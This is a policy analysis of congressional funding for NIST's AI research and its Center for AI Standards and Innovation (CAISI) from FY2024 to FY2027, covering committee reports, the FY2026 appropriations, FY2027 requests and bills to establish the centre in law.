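For FY2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science, the highest minimum it had set since at least FY2020. It also allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the same maximum it set for the AI Safety Institute in FY2024. The administration wants to more than double CAISI's budget for FY2027, but as of 5 December 2026 Congress had not settled FY2027 funding.

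### What the new name changed

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Officials said they dropped the word "safety" to reflect a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk. The change did not need Congress's approval because the Department of Commerce had created the institute without legislation. It also did not move any money, because the FY2025 continuing resolution set no amount for the institute.

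The change to CAISI mattered more for what appropriators asked the centre to do. For FY2026, the House committee wanted CAISI to compare Chinese and American models, while the Senate committee still put its CAISI money under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations".

### Four positions on FY2026

| | Administration's request | House committee | Senate committee | Final act and statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
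| STRS total ($ million) | 708.7 (derived) | 980.0 | 1,006.6 | 1,249.2 |
| AI research | No figure in the committees' AI directions | At least the FY2025 level | The FY2024 level | At least $55 million |
| CAISI | No figure in the committees' AI directions | Up to $10 million | $6 million | Up to $10 million |
| Purpose of the CAISI money | | National security evaluations of Chinese and US models | AI research, standards and testing | AI research, standards and testing |

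The House Appropriations Committee described its $980.0 million for STRS, NIST's laboratory account, as $271.3 million above the administration's request, which was therefore $708.7 million. The request would have cut the account by $148.5 million, or 17%, from FY2025. For NIST as a whole, the administration wanted about $833 million, 28% less than in FY2025. It justified the cut by accusing NIST of funding curricula that advanced "a radical climate agenda", as quoted by MeriTalk. The complaint was not about AI, but STRS pays for NIST's AI programme.

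The House committee restored the STRS account's total with earmarks but left the proposed cut to NIST's own research in place. The committee's STRS figure included $271.6 million for outside projects, which left $708.4 million for everything else, about $0.2 million less than the administration had requested. MeriTalk reported that House appropriators had rejected the proposed cuts and raised NIST's budget by nearly $123 million, which is wrong for NIST's own laboratories.

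The House committee's minimum for AI was also hard to check, because it was "no less than the fiscal year 2025 level" and Congress had set no AI level for that year. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Department of Commerce had also "failed to provide substantive spending plans" for FY2025. NIST's existing AI programme was about $35.0 million, and NIST planned to put $10.0 million of base funding into AI in FY2025. If the $10.0 million was on top of the existing programme, the House minimum was about $45 million. Otherwise, it was about $35 million.

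The Senate committee proposed a flat $6 million for CAISI and, "in addition", funding for NIST's other AI research at the FY2024 level. If that level was about $35.0 million, the proposal totals about $41 million. The committee also ordered a detailed spending plan for NIST's highest-priority laboratory programmes and, because the FY2025 plans were missing, reduced the department's freedom to transfer money.

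In the final statement, negotiators set the AI minimum in dollars, which neither committee had done, and at a higher level than either committee's wording implied. For CAISI, they took the amount, the words "up to" and the phrase about expanding NIST's AI efforts from the House report, and the purpose, "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", from the Senate report. CAISI could therefore receive $4 million more than the Senate committee had proposed, but it was no longer assured a fixed amount.

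### Is the $10 million part of the $55 million?

The $10 million is probably part of the $55 million, though the evidence is indirect. Federal Budget IQ quotes the two amounts from the final statement separately and leaves out the words that join them. The second quotation, "up to $10,000,000 is to expand on", needs an opening phrase. That phrase could be "of which", which would place the money inside the $55 million, or "within the funds provided", which Congress used in FY2024 and which could refer to the whole laboratory account.

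The first reading fits the figures better, because NIST's existing $35.0 million programme, the $10.0 million it planned for AI in FY2025 and $10 million for CAISI add up to exactly $55 million. This could be a coincidence, and the sum works only if the FY2025 money was in addition to the existing $35.0 million.

*NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, also divides the sum into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for research programmes. But it wrongly calls the money an earmark and the centre new, so it adds little support for that division.

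If the $55 million includes the $10 million for CAISI, NIST has at least $45 million for its other AI work, and more if CAISI gets less than its maximum. If the $10 million is separate, the two amounts could total $65 million, but only the $55 million is a minimum.

### What the money was for

In FY2024 Congress allowed money to be spent on establishing an institute. By FY2026 the centre existed, and Congress gave directions about its work. The negotiators described CAISI's purpose only briefly, and most of the detail is in the two committee reports, which still apply.

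The House committee wanted CAISI to:

- measure the capabilities of the most advanced Chinese models and compare them with American ones;
- find vulnerabilities in advanced models;
- estimate the gap between Chinese and US progress, and the capabilities China is likely to develop;
- assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models for China's own AI development.

The Senate committee also wanted assessments of foreign models, covering computing power, access to data and improvements in algorithms, and told NIST to publish unclassified versions regularly. Its other priorities were closer to the original institute's. It directed NIST to prioritise evaluating, auditing and red-teaming capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern. It encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable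 models before release, and to work towards such testing with companies during FY2026.

In the House report, the committee also told NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and testing methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation". (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) So although the centre's work expanded to include competition with China when its name changed, Congress was still interested in dangerous capabilities.

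Many of the other AI directions did not specify a dollar amount. The House committee asked for research on detecting AI-generated audio and guidance for federal agencies that adopt AI. The Senate committee supported a national database of synthetic content and encouraged a prize competition within a year for new ways to identify such content. NIST would have to fund these from its AI minimum or from elsewhere in its laboratory budget.

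### Was it an increase?

NIST's total appropriations rose by $690 million, or 60%, from FY2025. MacKenzie welcomed this "major increase in appropriations" in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, an article for an advocacy group, but nearly all of the increase was earmarks. Without them, NIST gained $27 million, or 2.3%, with about $40 million more for its own buildings and $13 million less for its own research.

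For the AI programme the claim has more support.

| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI level ($ million) | 35.0 (floor, estimated) | 35.0 to 45.0 (estimated) | 55.0 (floor) |
| Maximum for the institute or CAISI ($ million) | 10 | None set | 10 |
| STRS without earmarks ($ million) | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 |
| Remainder after the AI level ($ million) | 822.2 | 812.2 to 822.2 | 788.9 |

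The AI minimum rose by about $20 million, or 57%, from FY2024 to reach $55 million. The amount of new spending is less clear. Congress said the $55 million was for "ongoing" work, and if NIST was already spending $45 million in FY2025, the increase was $10 million, or 22%. In that case, part of the higher minimum only protected spending that NIST had already chosen.

Congress did not raise CAISI's $10 million maximum in FY2026. In a 2025 letter sent through Public Knowledge, supporters had treated the FY2024 limit as annual, and on that reading Congress renewed it for FY2026. The same amount also bought less after two years of inflation.

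The AI minimum rose while NIST's research budget shrank, so if NIST spent exactly the minimum on AI, its other laboratories had $23 million to $33 million less than in FY2025. AI funding had by then caught up with funding for quantum information science. The final AI minimum for FY2026 was $55 million, compared with the $54 million that the House committee had proposed for quantum.

### What CAISI spent and did in 2026

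The best guide to CAISI's budget is still the undated $11.0 million base in the FY2027 request. This figure is a budget level rather than a record of spending, but it suggests that NIST was funding the centre at around the maximum.

Neither committee gave a headcount for CAISI in its directions to NIST. The House committee required a report on the "resources, staffing, and operational capability" needed for national security evaluations of Chinese models and for comparing them with American ones. The report was due on 23 April 2026, 90 days after the act became law. The final statement required NIST to send it to the Senate appropriators as well.

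NIST lists an April 2026 CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The House committee had asked for this kind of work. CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation in government.

NIST's largest known AI award of the period went to two AI centres run with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, rather than to CAISI. NIST announced the $20 million award on 22 December 2025, according to the law firm King & Spalding. One centre is for manufacturing and the other is for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The award was twice CAISI's annual maximum. NIST made it a month before the FY2026 act became law, so it does not show how NIST divided the $55 million.

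### FY2027: a larger centre in a smaller NIST

The administration's FY2027 request would raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million while cutting STRS to $729.2 million. The Congressional Research Service puts the total NIST request at $853.9 million, less than half of the FY2026 total, though earmarks account for much of the drop. If CAISI received its increase, the rest of NIST's own research would lose about $132 million, or 16%.

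The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, along party lines. Most of the bill's cuts fell on science, research and economic programmes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The version reported two days later would give NIST $725 million for research outside earmarks, $119 million below FY2026 and $4 million below the administration's request (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). House appropriators had also matched the administration's request for NIST's own research almost exactly in FY2026.

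The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft on 12 November. The draft would provide $81.1 billion for all CJS agencies, about $3.8 billion more than the House bill. In the opening summary of its explanatory statement, the committee names AI among the fields it wants to support at NIST and two other science agencies, but gives no amount for AI there.

FY2027 began on 1 October without a regular CJS act. On 5 December agencies were running on a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. Funding would then lapse unless Congress passed a full-year act or another stopgap. A stopgap for the whole year would not give CAISI its $28.0 million. If it lacked detailed directions, as in FY2025, NIST could still expand the centre with its general research money but would not have to.

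### Bills to establish CAISI in law

An administration that can rename a centre on its own authority can also close it. Several bills would give CAISI a legal basis:

- **S. 3952, the Future of AI Innovation Act.** Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced it on 26 February 2026. It would also create AI testbeds with the national laboratories and set up prize competitions, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version in 2024, but it did not become law.
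- **H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act.** Representative Ted Lieu's bill directs NIST to establish the centre as one part of a much wider package, which also covers protections for AI whistleblowers, AI education and research, as the American Action Forum, a policy institute, summarises it.
- **H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act.** The House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in June 2026 by 29 votes to none.

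H.R. 9363 would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials. The amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish the centre. It would evaluate AI risks to national and economic security and work with companies on a voluntary basis. It could not regulate, make rules or enforce them, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

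That limit may help explain the unanimous vote, since members could support testing without accepting a regulator. Obernolte also included CAISI in a broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which places the centre in a title on governing the most advanced AI.

The House Science Committee approved bills on the same day that would add to NIST's duties. Roll Call lists bills on guidelines for making federal data usable in AI training, a pilot programme on documenting AI models, and standards for tracing the origin of digital content.

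### How much should CAISI get?

Obernolte has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is ten times the FY2026 maximum, more than three times the administration's request, and above the $93.7 million that Congress authorised for all of NIST's AI work in FY2025. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources.

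Supporters outside government have asked for full funding without insisting on a specific amount. In an April letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged House appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work in FY2027, including research on testing and on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers). The strongest support for their case is that appropriators asked CAISI to track Chinese models, look for catastrophic risks and prepare to test the most capable systems before release, but kept the funding maximum from the year in which the institute was being set up.

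The case for restraint is partly about control. The National Taxpayers Union (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, argued that the government's capacity to evaluate AI was growing faster than the rules for governing it, and that the work was spread across NIST, CAISI, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. It wanted Congress to renew the National AI Initiative Act, with lasting arrangements for coordination, reporting and funding. This is an argument for settling the centre's role before expanding it, and the unanimous House committee vote suggests that many supporters of a larger CAISI would accept doing so. The Senate committee's complaint about missing spending plans supports the same approach, since Congress cannot easily judge a request for more money from a department that has not explained how it used its previous funding.

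In their FY2026 report, House appropriators called for reversing the "unsustainable growth of the Federal Government" and limited increases to key national interests, including countering China. CAISI's work on Chinese models fits that exception, which may be why the committee offered it $10 million in a bill that cut NIST's own research by 17%.

The harder problem is finding the money. An increase to $28.0 million could fit within NIST's research budget at a moderate cost to other laboratories. At $100 million, CAISI would take 14% of the $725 million in the House bill for FY2027. Unless Congress increased the STRS appropriation, that growth would reduce funding for NIST's other measurement work.
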